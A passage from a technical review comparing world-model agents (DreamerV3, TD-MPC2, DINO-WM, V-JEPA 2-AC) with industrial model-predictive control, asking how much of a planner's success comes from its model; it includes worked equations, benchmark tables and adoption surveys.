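loss = −Σ [ A_t · log π(a_t | s_t) + η·H(π) ], with A_t = (R_t − v_t) / max(1, S)

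A_t is positive when an action does better than the critic predicted, and training then makes that action more likely. The entropy H measures how random the policy is, and rewarding it with a small weight, η = 0.0003, keeps the actor exploring. Unlike a tree search, DreamerV3's actor tries only one action per imagined state, and training shifts its probabilities slightly each time, over a very large number of trajectories.

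### One setting for rewards of 1 and 10,000

Dividing by S lets the same value of η work for every task. S is the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of recent returns, smoothed over time. If returns in a game span 5,000 points, an action that earns 500 more than expected gets A = 0.1. If returns span only 0.02 because the agent has hardly found any reward, the algorithm divides by 1 instead. Dividing by 0.02 would inflate a chance fluctuation of 0.01 to 0.5, which would outweigh the incentive to explore. MuZero's min-max scaling solves a similar problem inside its search tree.

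Large numbers also cause trouble for the networks that predict them. Suppose one task pays 1 and another pays 10,000, and an untrained network predicts 0 for both. With the usual squared error, the training signal is 10,000 times as strong in one task as in the other, so no single learning rate suits both. DreamerV3 compresses such numbers with

symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1)

This gives symlog(1) = 0.69 and symlog(10,000) = 9.21, which reduces the ratio from 10,000 to about 13. An inverse function, symexp, turns 9.21 back into 10,000. Unlike an ordinary logarithm, symlog is defined for zero and negative numbers. However, it is less precise at large values. An error of 0.01 in the network's output amounts to 0.02 points at a reward of 1 and about 100 points at 10,000.

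Squared error on the symlog scale works for observations such as joint angles, but it gives inaccurate predictions for random rewards. If a state leads to a reward of 0 or 10,000 with equal probability, the average is 5,000. On the symlog scale, the two rewards are 0 and 9.21, so the network would learn to predict the midpoint, 4.605. Converting that back with symexp gives only 99.

DreamerV3 therefore uses two-hot targets for rewards and returns. The network assigns probabilities to a fixed set of values, or bins, whose symlogs run from −20 to 20, and predicts the average of the bins weighted by those probabilities. The training target for a number puts weight only on the two nearest bins. If there were a bin at every whole number on the symlog scale, the target for 10,000 would put weights of 0.864 and 0.136 on the bins at 8,102 and 22,025. The target for a reward of 1 would put weights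 of 0.418 and 0.582 on the bins at 0 and 1.72. Training compares only the probabilities, so the strength of the signal no longer depends on the size of the reward, and the network can correctly predict 5,000 in the random case.

### Results and the settings that did change

Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on eight benchmarks. The last column compares its score with that of another strong agent.

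| Benchmark | Tasks | Environment steps | Replay ratio | Parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | 57 | 200 million | 32 | 200 million | Median 830% of human score (MuZero 693%) |
| Atari, little data | 26 | 400,000 | 128 | 200 million | Mean 125% of human score (IRIS 105%) |
| DMLab, 3D mazes and puzzles | 30 | 100 million | 32 | 200 million | 71% of human score, capped per task (IMPALA 66% with ten times the data) |
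| ProcGen, randomised games | 16 | 50 million | 64 | 200 million | 66.0 (PPG 64.9) |
| BSuite, diagnostic tasks | 23 | Varies | 1,024 | 200 million | 66% (Bootstrapped DQN 60%) |
| Robot control from joint data | 18 | 500,000 | 512 | 12 million | Ahead of D4PG |
| Robot control from images | 20 | 1 million | 512 | 12 million | Ahead of DrQ-v2 |
| Minecraft | 1 | 100 million | 32 | 200 million | Return of 9.1, with 12 items worth 1 each (IMPALA 7.1) |

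The benchmarks overlap, so the total counts some tasks twice. All 26 games in the low-data Atari test are also among the 57 in the larger one, and the 18 control tasks that use joint data are among the 20 that use images. Still, PPO, a standard algorithm that learns without a world model, did much worse than DreamerV3 with its own fixed settings, with a median of 180% in Atari.

Model size and replay ratio are exceptions to DreamerV3's fixed configuration. The replay ratio is the number of recorded steps the agent trains on for each new step it collects. It varies by a factor of 32 across the benchmarks because the developers chose it to fit each benchmark's data budget. They used the smaller network for robot control because it was faster and, they report, performed equally well. Neither choice requires much knowledge of the domain, and DreamerV3 needs far fewer changes than MuZero. The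 *Nature* version of the paper, *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models*, repeats the claim of "a single configuration" in its abstract.

Outside users have tuned DreamerV3 for their own tasks. *DreamerV3 for Traffic Signal Control* (2025) treats model size and replay ratio as settings to tune. In one of its traffic scenarios, a small model worked with a much wider range of replay ratios than a large one. *Flying on Imagination* (2026) tuned the size of the model's internal state and the length of training sequences for a flying robot. This tuning doesn't show that the defaults would have failed, but it does mean that the "out of the box" results come mainly from the developers' own benchmarks.

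DreamerV3 is also no longer the strongest world-model agent in every domain. *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* reports that it reached 53.2% of the maximum reward after a million steps in Craftax-classic, a 2D survival game. The paper's new world-model agent reached 69.7%, and humans reached 65.0%. Its developers started with a new policy architecture and a strong agent that had no world model, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to a better world model.

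### Diamonds in Minecraft

Each Minecraft episode takes place in a new random world and lasts up to 30 minutes. The player has to obtain a chain of 12 items, from a log to an iron pickaxe and finally a diamond, which takes experienced humans about 20 minutes. All ten DreamerV3 agents found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, without human recordings or a sequence of easier lessons. None of the agents trained for comparison found any. But even at the end of training, DreamerV3 obtained a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes.

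The developers made the task easier by giving a reward for each of the 12 items and telling the agent which ones it had already obtained. They also adopted a modified block-breaking rule from earlier work, because the standard game requires the player to hold a key down for a long time. An agent that samples a new action at every step is bad at this. If it pressed the key with 90% probability at each step, it would hold it for three seconds, or 60 steps, in about 0.2% of attempts. The modified rule compensates for a weakness in how the agent acts, and a more accurate world model alone would not remove that weakness.

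### Where it fails

In BSuite's Deep Sea task, only one long sequence of unrewarded moves leads to the reward. DreamerV3 scored 0.00, while Bootstrapped DQN, which has no world model but explores systematically, scored 1.00. DreamerV3 probably never found the reward, so its model could not have learned about it.

Atari gives similar evidence. DreamerV3 and MuZero both scored below the human tester in Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Skiing and Solaris. In Montezuma's Revenge, DreamerV3 scored 1,852, better than MuZero's 0 but below PPO's 2,368. Only MuZero searches when it acts, so the difficulty it shares with DreamerV3 is more likely to come from how the agents gather data than from whether they search.

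Results on the low-data Atari test hint that search when acting can help. EfficientZero, which uses a tree search, had a mean score of 190%, compared with 125% for DreamerV3. But EfficientZero also restarted levels early to encounter more varied situations, so the scores don't show how much the search contributed.

### Which parts of the recipe matter

Hafner and colleagues removed DreamerV3's robustness devices one at a time on 14 tasks. Each removal lowered the average score. Removing the treatment of the mismatch terms, which includes free bits, had the largest effect, followed by return normalisation and then two-hot targets. Each device was critical on some tasks and made little difference on others, as one would expect if different domains cause different numerical problems.

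On the same tasks, the researchers also tested which training signals the world model needs. In one version, they stopped errors in reconstructing the observation from shaping the model's internal state, and in another they did the same for errors in predicting rewards and values. Performance fell much more without the reconstruction signal. MuZero, by contrast, doesn't use reconstruction.

Later work suggests that reconstruction is dispensable. In *R2-Dreamer*, Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026) rebuilt DreamerV3 independently and removed the network that reconstructs images. They instead trained the internal state to correlate with the encoder's features, one feature at a time, while minimizing overlap between features. They left the rest of the world model and the method for training the actor and critic unchanged. The new agent was competitive with DreamerV3 on 20 control tasks and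 50 robot-arm tasks, and trained 1.59 times as fast. DreamerV3 thus seems to need a rich training signal that doesn't depend on reward, and image reconstruction is one way to supply it.

Morihira and colleagues also shrank the objects that matter in some control tasks, such as a target that a robot arm has to reach. The new agent did substantially better on these tasks than DreamerV3, which uses much of its capacity to reproduce the background. This supports the attribution claim, because the researchers changed only how the model learns. The support is limited, though, because each agent's actor and critic trained on its own model's states, so they changed too. Hafner and colleagues' finding that larger networks score higher is even weaker evidence, because their larger versions enlarge the actor and critic along with the world model.

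### What carries over to a new domain

DreamerV3 starts each task with an untrained world model, critic and actor. Its developers describe a single world model for many domains as a goal for future research. Their results are therefore strong evidence that one learning procedure can produce capable agents in many domains, but they provide little evidence about whether one search algorithm can do the same.

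Practice on imagined trajectories counts as background planning, and in that sense DreamerV3 ran the same planning code with a different model in every task. But this planning ran while the model was still learning, and it produced a policy tied to that model. When the finished agent acts, it uses the sequence model and the encoder to keep track of its situation, but not the dynamics predictor. Replacing that predictor with a perfect one after training would therefore not change the agent's actions, but replacing the encoder would probably ruin its play, because the actor has learned to respond to one particular set of codes.

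A better model can still improve DreamerV3 if the actor trains with it. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap report in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* that a successor, Dreamer 4, trained its policy inside a more accurate world model and obtained diamonds after learning only from recorded play.

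## Model-predictive control in industry

Model-predictive control (MPC) keeps planning with its model for as long as the machine runs, unlike a trained DreamerV3 agent. In an oil refinery, it solves a new planning problem about once a minute. Engineers reuse the optimiser and supply a separate model for each plant (the system being controlled, such as a furnace, a paper machine or a car engine). Companies have worked this way since the 1970s, so MPC provides evidence about reuse that laboratory benchmarks can't.

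### The planning problem and the loop

At every step the controller measures or estimates the current state x_0. It then looks for the inputs u_0, …, u_(N−1) that

minimise Σ (k = 0 to N−1) ℓ(x_k, u_k) + V_f(x_N)

subject to

- x_(k+1) = f(x_k, u_k), the model;
- u_min ≤ u_k ≤ u_max, the limits on the inputs;
- y_min ≤ g(x_k) ≤ y_max, the limits on the outputs.

An input is something the controller can adjust, such as the flow of fuel to a furnace. An output is a quantity the engineers care about, such as the furnace's temperature, and g computes it from the state. N is the horizon, the number of steps in the plan, and ℓ is the cost of a single step. V_f, the terminal cost, estimates the cost of everything after the horizon, so it has the same role as the value function in MuZero.

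*A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) identifies four kinds of penalty in commercial controllers. The optimiser penalises outputs that stray from their targets or break a soft limit, and inputs that stray from their most economical settings or change abruptly. These aims conflict, and numerical weights set the trade-offs between them.

The solution is a list of N inputs, but the controller applies only the first, u_0, before it measures the plant and plans again. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes each of these problems as "open-loop", which means that the plan does not account for later measurements; the controller uses them when it replans.

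Most commercial controllers also use sensor readings to correct their predictions. If the model predicted 80 °C and the sensor reads 83 °C, the controller adds 3 degrees to all its later predictions. For stable plants, this removes any lasting offset from the target, even when the model is somewhat wrong.

### Fitting a model to a plant

Aircraft designers can start from the equations of motion, but refinery units differ so much from one another that the cost of deriving a model from physics and chemistry is hard to justify. Refinery engineers usually use system identification instead. They change the plant's inputs, record how the outputs respond, fit a model to the data, and check its predictions.

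Take a plant that follows x' = a·x + b·u, where x' is the next state and a and b are unknown. An engineer starts it at x = 0, holds the input at 1, and reads 0.5 and then 0.95. The first reading gives b = 0.5. The second gives 0.95 = 0.5a + 0.5, so a = 0.9. Real readings contain noise, so the software uses many of them and picks the a and b that minimise

Σ (x_(k+1) − a·x_k − b·u_k)²

The changes of input are essential. If the engineer held the input at 1 and waited for the same plant to settle, x would stay at 5. Any model with 5a + b = 5 would fit those readings exactly, including the false one with a = 0.8 and b = 1.

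Building the model takes a long time on a real plant. Qin and Badgwell describe tests that run day and night for 5 to 15 days, during which engineers monitor the plant and each input is stepped up or down 8 to 15 times. The engineers then try the controller in simulation. Before letting it control the plant, they run it there in a prediction-only mode and compare its predictions with what happens. At the time of the survey, engineers had no tool for judging whether they had enough data, and they generally tested plants for longer than necessary.

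Qin and Badgwell warn that models fitted purely to test data can't generally predict behaviour outside the range of the test. *Generative Model Predictive Control in Manufacturing Processes* (2025) finds the same weakness in neural networks and other machine-learned models. Models derived from physics cover a wider range of conditions but cost more to develop.

Papers on building control typically put modelling at around 75% of an MPC project's budget. This estimate is often repeated and deserves some caution, though the length of the plant tests makes it believable. If it is roughly right, reusing the optimiser saves the smaller part of the work.

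The expense continues after installation. Feedstock changes and equipment wears, so a model that was accurate at first gradually stops matching its plant. *Model Predictive Control in Industry* (Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2015) cites a survey in Japan in which 33% of MPC users said that dealing with this deterioration was a major problem.

### Two plants and one optimiser

A small calculation isolates what the model contributes. Suppose x is a deviation from the target, and the controller looks two steps ahead and minimises

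x_1² + x_2² + u_0² + u_1²

With no control input (u = 0), a deviation shrinks by 10% a step in the stable plant, x' = 0.9x + 0.5u, and grows by 20% a step in the unstable plant, x' = 1.2x + 0.5u.

The optimiser works backwards. Whatever x_1 turns out to be, the best last input is u_1 = −0.4a·x_1, and the last step then costs 0.8a²·x_1². The first input therefore has to minimise c·x_1² + u_0², with c = 1 + 0.8a². The solution is

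u_0 = −0.5·a·c / (1 + 0.25·c) · x_0

For the stable plant, c is 1.648 and the first move is −0.525x. For the unstable plant, c is 2.152 and the first move is −0.840x. The same formula works for both plants, given the right value of a.

| Real plant | Model in the controller | First move | Deviation after 1 step | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | −0.525x | 0.637x | 0.011x |
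| Unstable | Unstable | −0.840x | 0.780x | 0.084x |
| Unstable | Stable | −0.525x | 0.937x | 0.524x |

With the wrong model, the controller still brings the unstable plant back towards its target, but more than half of the deviation remains after ten steps. The last two rows use the same optimiser, cost function and plant, so the model accounts for the whole difference. Testing the attribution claim requires this kind of comparison, which game benchmarks seldom provide.

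*Practical Factors of Envelope Model Setup* (Blum, 2018) compared models for a model-predictive controller that cools a single-zone building while electricity prices vary. The cost of cooling differed by up to 20% between the best and worst models, mainly because of the models' structure and the initial guesses used to fit them.

### Horizon, weights and terminal cost

An exact model isn't enough, however. With the same unstable plant and its correct model, an engineer might raise the weight on both inputs from 1 to 10 to reduce wear on a valve. The first move then drops to −0.136x, and the deviation now grows by 13% a step. Over the optimiser's two-step horizon, a larger input would add more penalty than it removes, so the controller applies very little, and the same problem recurs at the next step with a larger deviation.

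The model here is already perfect, and there are two ways to repair this failure without changing it. One is to lengthen the horizon. With four steps the deviation still grows by 3% a step, but with five it shrinks by 2% a step. The other is to keep two steps and improve the value function by raising the weight on x_2² from 1 to 20.5, so that this term roughly equals the total penalty for controlling the plant from x_2 onwards forever. The deviation is then multiplied by 0.793 at each step.

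Proofs that MPC is stable usually rest on terminal conditions of this sort. The designer requires every plan to end in a region where a simple backup controller can keep the plant within all its limits, and makes V_f large enough to cover that controller's future costs. After each step, the optimiser can then form a permissible plan by dropping the move just made and adding one move of the backup controller to the end. This plan's cost is lower than the previous plan's by at least the cost of the completed step. The plan the optimiser chooses has a cost no higher than this, so the cost keeps falling until the plant reaches its target. The argument assumes that the model matches the plant, and it fails without the terminal conditions.

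None of the commercial products in Qin and Badgwell's survey made full use of such results. One, DMC-plus, approximated a terminal condition and switched itself off if a plan ended too far from its target. Engineers otherwise relied on long simulation tests, and few regarded stability as a serious problem in practice.

They do regard tuning as one. Forbes and colleagues show a controller with one input and one output, where the weight on input changes has to rise tenfold to alter the response noticeably. Even after ruling out the two most aggressive settings, an engineer has to choose a value between 10 and 1,000, largely by trial and error. Larger controllers have many such weights.

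Paper mills swap models routinely, because one machine makes several grades of paper and responds differently to each. Engineers group the grades by weight and fit a model to a representative grade from each group. They also tune the controller for each group, so the model and the tuning change together when production moves from one group to another. MPC keeps its parts more separate than MuZero does, but in this common use, too, the record doesn't show how much of the success is due to the model.

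### Which solver a model needs

The form of the model also determines which optimiser can handle it. With a linear model, a quadratic cost and simple limits, the planning problem is a quadratic program. It has no false optima where a solver could get stuck, and standard software solves it reliably. Industrial control hardware often has little memory or computing power, and *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) notes that researchers commonly keep to this simple form.

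With a nonlinear model, that guarantee no longer holds. Solvers usually solve a linear approximation of the problem and repeat from the new point, which takes longer and may find only a locally optimal plan. If an input can only be on or off, the problem becomes mixed-integer, and the solver has to search among combinations. A single pump that can be on or off at each of 20 steps has 2^20, or about a million, possible schedules.

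Speed also matters, because a refinery controller has a minute to find a plan, while one that tracks a missile has a few milliseconds. For such fast uses, one product in the survey ignored the limits on the inputs while solving the problem, then reduced any input that exceeded its limit. This is fast enough, but the result is generally not optimal.

The loop of predicting, optimising and replanning can therefore be reused in very different plants, though the code inside it may have to change. An engineer who replaces a linear model with a more accurate nonlinear one may also have to change the solver. If the plant's control cycle is too short for the new solver to run, the added accuracy is of no use.

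### From Shell and Adersa to a standard product

Lee and Markus described the same loop in a 1967 textbook on optimal control, before industry adopted it. Engineers also had Rudolf Kalman's methods from the early 1960s, which compute an optimal controller in advance for linear plants with quadratic costs. Those methods spread in aerospace but had little effect on refineries and chemical works.

One reason, according to Qin and Badgwell, was that Kalman's approach generally didn't account for constraints. A refinery unit is often most profitable when it runs right at several limits, such as a maximum temperature, and a controller that ignores those limits has to keep the unit a safe distance from them. Accurate models were also expensive, and many plant engineers either didn't know the theory or thought it impractical.

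Two industrial groups worked around these obstacles in the early 1970s. Shell Oil first applied its method, dynamic matrix control (DMC), in 1973, and two of its engineers, Cutler and Ramaker, presented it in 1979. In France, Jacques Richalet and colleagues at the company Adersa developed software called IDCOM, for "identification and command", and described it at a conference in 1976. They had used it on a distillation column in a refinery, a power station's steam generator and a PVC plant. They reported gains of $150,000 a year from the column and energy savings of $220,000 a year from the PVC plant.

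DMC's model was a list of numbers that recorded how an output responds, step by step, to a lasting change in an input. Engineers could get this list from a plant test without a theory of the process. But the list is finite, so it works only for plants whose output settles. In the unstable plant of the example, a constant input of 1 produces outputs of 0.5, 1.1, 1.82 and ever larger numbers, which no finite list can represent. Controllers that used a state-space model, like the equations in the example, later removed this restriction. Qin and Badgwell conclude that the form of the model largely defines a product's "technical scope", which is among the most direct support for the attribution claim in the industrial literature.

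The next step in DMC's history supports the other side, because the improvement came from a better optimiser. The original version handled plant limits through improvised additions to a least-squares calculation. In 1983 Shell's engineers presented QDMC, which kept the same kind of model and objective function but solved a quadratic program that included the limits as constraints. This gave engineers a systematic way to run plants close to their limits.

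### How far it has spread, and who chose the plants

Qin and Badgwell asked vendors in 1999 how many MPC applications they had installed.

| Area | With linear models | With nonlinear models |
|---|---|---|
| Refining | 1,985 | 13 |
| Petrochemicals | 550 | 0 |
| Chemicals | 144 | 22 |
| Pulp and paper | 68 | 1 |
| Food processing | 51 | 9 |
| Furnaces | 45 | 0 |
| Mining and metallurgy | 37 | 0 |
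| Polymers | 17 | 21 |
| Utilities | 14 | 7 |
| Aerospace and defence | 13 | 0 |
| Air and gas | 10 | 18 |
| Automotive | 7 | 0 |
| Unclassified | 1,601 | 2 |
| Total | 4,542 | 93 |

The total was more than twice that of five years earlier, and the largest controller handled 603 outputs and 283 inputs in a single problem. The total is rough because each vendor decided what counted as one application, so an engine controller that sold thousands of copies might appear once. It also leaves out the controllers that oil and chemical companies built for themselves.

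Still, several thousand installations are strong evidence that the division of labour works at scale. Engineers who didn't write the optimiser can fit a model to their own plant and get useful control from it. The evidence that this works across a wide range of industries is weaker, since refining, petrochemicals and chemicals make up 91% of the linear applications whose area is known.

More recent evidence comes from opinions. *Industry Engagement with Control Research* (Samad, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) reports a March 2018 survey of an industry committee in the International Federation of Automatic Control, a worldwide body of control engineers. Of the 77 members, 66 replied, and 62% of those said that MPC had a high impact in practice, compared with 65% for system identification. The share for MPC was similar among members with a background in process plants, aerospace and the car industry.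 Looking ahead, 85% of respondents expected MPC to have a high impact.

PID control, however, scored 91%. A PID controller sets the plant's input from the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. It generally needs no model of the plant and does no search, and engineers adapt it to a new plant by adjusting a few numbers. The IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) calls MPC the most successful advanced technology in process control but notes that PID loops still dominate most applications. Industry's most portable controller therefore has no world model or planner. This is a reason not to infer from portability alone that a system's reach comes from its model.

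Some fields have hardly adopted MPC. *A tutorial overview of model predictive control for continuous crystallization* (2025) reports that PID still dominates industrial crystallisation. In *Model Predictive Control for Industrial Control Systems at CERN*, Schofield (2025) explains that classical controllers prevail in the technical infrastructure of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Commercial aircraft still use PID loops, which Samad and colleagues attribute partly to the long certification required for any new controller. A lack of MPC applications in a field may therefore reflect regulation or habit as easily as a planner's limits.

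The successes are also a selected sample, because Qin and Badgwell invited only companies with documented successful applications, and vendors have little reason to publicise failed projects. An installed controller may also be idle. A Dow engineer told Chemical Processing, in *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control*, that operators must turn a controller off when they can't explain what it is doing.

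Experts also chose where to try MPC and favoured plants that suit it. Refinery processes are slow and close enough to linear for a simple model. A chemical reactor's output may be worth tens of millions of dollars a year, which easily pays for an engineer to keep its controller tuned. Di Cairano (2012), in *An Industry Perspective on MPC in Large Volumes Applications*, contrasts this with the car industry, where one controller has to work in many cheaper, faster units. Nobody can tune each car's controller by hand, so a method that needs such tuning could succeed in every refinery and still fail in cars.

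## Learned models under a fixed optimiser in simulated control and robotics

When engineers change an industrial controller's model, they may also have to change its solver, because many solvers depend on the model's mathematical form. Robotics researchers often avoid this by using optimisers that need the model only to test candidate plans. The model can then be any neural network that predicts the results of actions, and researchers can replace it without changing the optimiser. This comes closer to changing the model alone than anything in the record of the game-playing systems.

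### Planning by sampling

The cross-entropy method (CEM) looks for a good sequence of H actions in five steps:

1. It starts with a mean and a spread for each action in the plan.
2. It draws N random plans from bell curves with those means and spreads.
3. The world model predicts where each plan leads, and a cost function scores the result.
4. It keeps the K cheapest plans, called elites, and sets each mean and spread to match them.
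5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times. The robot then executes the first action, or the first few, and plans again.

Model-predictive path integral control (MPPI) changes step 4. It weights each plan in proportion to exp(−cost/λ), so plans with lower cost count for more. The temperature λ controls how strongly the weighting favours the lowest-cost plans.

Suppose a gripper has to move 5 cm to the right, the plan has one action, and the model predicts that action a moves the gripper a cm. The cost is (5 − a)², and the search starts with a mean of 0 and a spread of 5. Six samples might look like this:

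| Sampled action a | Cost | Weight in CEM (K = 3) | Weight in MPPI (λ = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 64 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 25 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 9 | 1/3 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.44 |
| 9 | 16 | 0 | 0.02 |

CEM moves the mean to 4 and narrows the spread to 1.6, while MPPI moves it to 4.8 and narrows the spread to 1.4. With either method, the next samples will cluster near the right answer.

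Both methods use the world model only in step 3, and neither needs the model's equations or gradients. *Reconstruction or Semantics* (2026) compares world models with CEM as the common planner, partly because gradient-based planners are more sensitive to model errors.

### TD-MPC2 on 104 tasks

In *TD-MPC2*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) tested an agent that plans with MPPI on 104 simulated tasks. Of these, 39 come from DMControl (mostly balancing, swinging and walking), 50 from Meta-World (a robot arm), 5 from ManiSkill2 (handling objects) and 10 from MyoSuite (a hand moved by simulated muscles). They trained a separate agent for each task with one set of hyperparameters. A few settings vary between tasks by fixed rules: the discount γ depends on episode length, and the planner gets two extra rounds when actions have 20 or more dimensions.

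TD-MPC2 did better overall than SAC, a standard agent without a world model, even though SAC's settings varied by task. The developers ran no experiments on MyoSuite before the ones they reported, so they can't have tuned the agent to it. This is good evidence for the portability claim within continuous control. The planner is the obstacle outside continuous control. Hansen and colleagues call extending the method to discrete actions, such as button presses, an open problem and suggest replacing the planner with a tree search like MuZero's.

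The agent learns five functions together: an encoder, a latent dynamics model that predicts the next internal state, a reward predictor, a value function Q and a policy prior. At each decision, MPPI scores 512 three-action plans, 24 of them drawn from the policy prior, and takes a weighted average of the best 64. A plan's score is the discounted sum of its predicted rewards plus Q's discounted estimate of the return after the third action. In DMControl, three actions cover only 6 of an episode's 1,000 simulation steps. With γ = 0.99, 97% of any error in Q passes into the score. Q has 59% of the standard agent's parameters, and the dynamics model has 16%.

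*Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports that much of TD-MPC2's performance in complex walking tasks comes from planning while acting, and that the policy network alone does worse. This gap between the policy network and the planner also harms planning, because Q estimates the returns of the weaker policy network rather than those of the planner's behaviour.

*TD-M(PC)²* (2025) proves that an agent planning H steps ahead depends on value errors at most γ^(H−1) times as much as one acting greedily on the value function. With TD-MPC2's settings in DMControl, the guaranteed reduction is only 2%.

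Experiments on related agents also suggest that the value function matters, but they are small. *TACTIC* (2026), which describes a robot that plans with MPPI and uses its whole arm to push and touch things, reports 6 successes in 10 maze trials with a terminal value and 2 in 10 without. If the value function made no difference, a gap that large would still arise by chance about one time in six. In *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026), returning to the standard training target for the value function cut the mean score on a balancing task from 387 to 186, but the full agent's scores had a standard deviation of 255.

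How much planning adds depends on the policy. *MODIP* (2026) reports that planning helped substantially in a running task and two kitchen tasks, where the policy alone was inadequate. In two other locomotion tasks, the policy alone did nearly as well as the full planner.

### One agent for 80 tasks

Hansen and colleagues also trained single agents on 80 tasks at once, using 545 million recorded transitions from 240 single-task agents. The tasks involve 12 different robot bodies, by the count in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (2025). A learned vector for each task feeds into all five functions. The average score, on a scale up to 100, rose steadily with size:

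| Parameters | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 16.0 |
| 5 million | 49.5 |
| 19 million | 57.1 |
| 48 million | 68.0 |
| 317 million | 70.6 |

The encoder, policy prior and value function also grew, and the number of separate Q-networks went from two to eight, so we cannot credit the whole gain to a better world model.

A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix is more informative because it does not change the trained networks. The researchers modified the planner of a 19-million-parameter agent to penalise plans on which the Q-networks disagreed. A mild penalty raised the score from 56.5 to 62.0, and one ten times as strong lowered it to 44.1. The improvement equals most of the gain from enlarging the agent from 5 to 19 million parameters, and it came entirely from changing how the planner scores plans.

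The agent needed more training for new tasks. Hansen and colleagues trained one on 70 tasks, then fine-tuned all of it on each of 10 others, starting from the vector of a similar task that they picked by hand. After 20,000 steps, it scored about twice as high as an agent trained from scratch. *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* (2025) introduced a successor, Newt, which learned 200 tasks with language instructions. According to a model card on AlphaNeural, its developers don't expect the released networks to work reliably on unseen tasks without fine-tuning.

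### DINO-WM and goals given as pictures

TD-MPC2 has to learn each task's rewards. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, removed the rewards, the value function and the policy prior, so only a world model, a cost and an optimiser remain. The user supplies a picture of the desired result. A vision network called DINOv2, which other researchers had trained on general images, converts the current picture and the goal picture into grids of features. A second network predicts how the features change with each action. CEM then minimises

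cost = ‖ẑ_T − z_goal‖²

the squared distance between the predicted final features and those of the goal.

Zhou and colleagues planned with several models trained on the same recorded data. These are the success rates over 50 pairs of starts and goals:

| World model | Maze | Two rooms with a door | Two-joint arm | Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 98% | 96% | 92% | 90% |
| DINO-WM with one summary vector per image | 96% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
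| DreamerV3 | 100% | 100% | 64% | 30% |
| IRIS | 74% | 4% | 18% | 32% |
| TD-MPC2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In Push-T, the agent must push a T-shaped block into a given position, which requires precise predictions of contact. DINO-WM has its largest lead over the next best model there, at 90% against 44%, while DreamerV3 did slightly better than DINO-WM in the maze and the two-room task. TD-MPC2's design had handled 104 tasks with rewards, but it scored zero on all four tasks here. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the lack of rewards, from which TD-MPC2 normally learns what to encode.

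But the comparison changes the objective along with the model, because the optimiser minimises a distance between features and each model has its own features. A model could predict the block's motion well and still fail if its encoder gives little weight to the block's angle.

Other experiments in the same paper avoid this problem because the DINOv2 encoder stays frozen. Zhou and colleagues retrained only the predictor on different amounts of Push-T data, leaving the cost function and CEM unchanged. Success rose from 8% with 200 recorded trajectories to 48% with 1,000 and 92% with 18,500. When they gave the predictor access to future frames during training, it learned to copy from them instead of predicting, and success fell from 92% to 8%. The planner has no value function or policy prior that could also have changed, so these experiments show unusually clearly that a better model makes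 a planner more capable.

The paper also reports the reverse experiment, which keeps the model fixed and changes the optimiser. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a single plan to lower its predicted cost. When the agent executed its whole plan without replanning, CEM succeeded in 80% of mazes and gradient descent in 22%. In Push-T, the rates were 86% and 28%. The 58-point gap in Push-T is about as large as the gap between DINO-WM and DreamerV3 on that task. Replanning also raised CEM's success in the two-room task from 74% to 96%.

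The method is slow, taking 53 seconds to find one plan with 100 samples and 10 rounds. The developers chose Push-T goals that the agent could reach within 25 steps. They set each prediction to cover five simulation steps in most environments and one step for ropes and loose particles.

### V-JEPA 2-AC on real robot arms

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) applies the same idea to physical robots. Its encoder learned from more than a million hours of video, mostly from the internet. The researchers froze the encoder and trained a predictor with 300 million parameters on under 62 hours of recordings of a Franka robot arm, without rewards or task labels. They tested the combined system, V-JEPA 2-AC, on arms of the same type in two laboratories that don't appear in the recordings.

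One baseline was Octo, a policy that learned to imitate demonstrations and does no search. Another was Cosmos, a video generator that the researchers adapted to predict the results of robot actions and used with CEM as the planner.

| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Cosmos, lab 2 | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 0% | 60% |
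| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Move while holding the cup | 15% | 75% | – | 60% |
| Move while holding the box | 70% | 75% | – | 70% |
| Pick up and place the cup | 15% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up and place the box | 10% | 65% | 0% | 50% |

These percentages come from 10 trials per laboratory, so differences of 10 or 20 points mean little. V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded more often at placing the box than at grasping it, even though placing it requires grasping it first. Chance and the extra goal pictures in the placing task may each explain part of this.

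The comparison between V-JEPA 2-AC and Cosmos comes closest here to replacing the model in a physical robot. Both systems used CEM with 10 rounds, but Cosmos was so slow that the researchers gave it only 80 samples per round, compared with 800 for V-JEPA 2-AC. Cosmos still took 4 minutes per action, while V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds. Cosmos might have done better with equal samples, but a pick-and-place attempt already took over an hour with 80. A model's speed therefore affects how much the planner can search, however accurate the model's predictions are.

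V-JEPA 2-AC planned only one action ahead, a movement of at most about 13 cm. This works for reaching, where each step can bring the picture closer to the goal. In pick-and-place, however, the gripper first has to go to the object, which may lie in another direction. The researchers supplied the long-range plan as three pictures: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the final scene. The robot worked toward these for 4, 10 and 4 steps respectively, on a schedule set in advance, with CEM planning the short movements.

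They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked, because the model has to infer the directions of movement from the image. In one test, the model's cost was lowest at about half the correct movement. The arm could still approach its goal because it took a new picture and planned again after every action.

### One model, several planners

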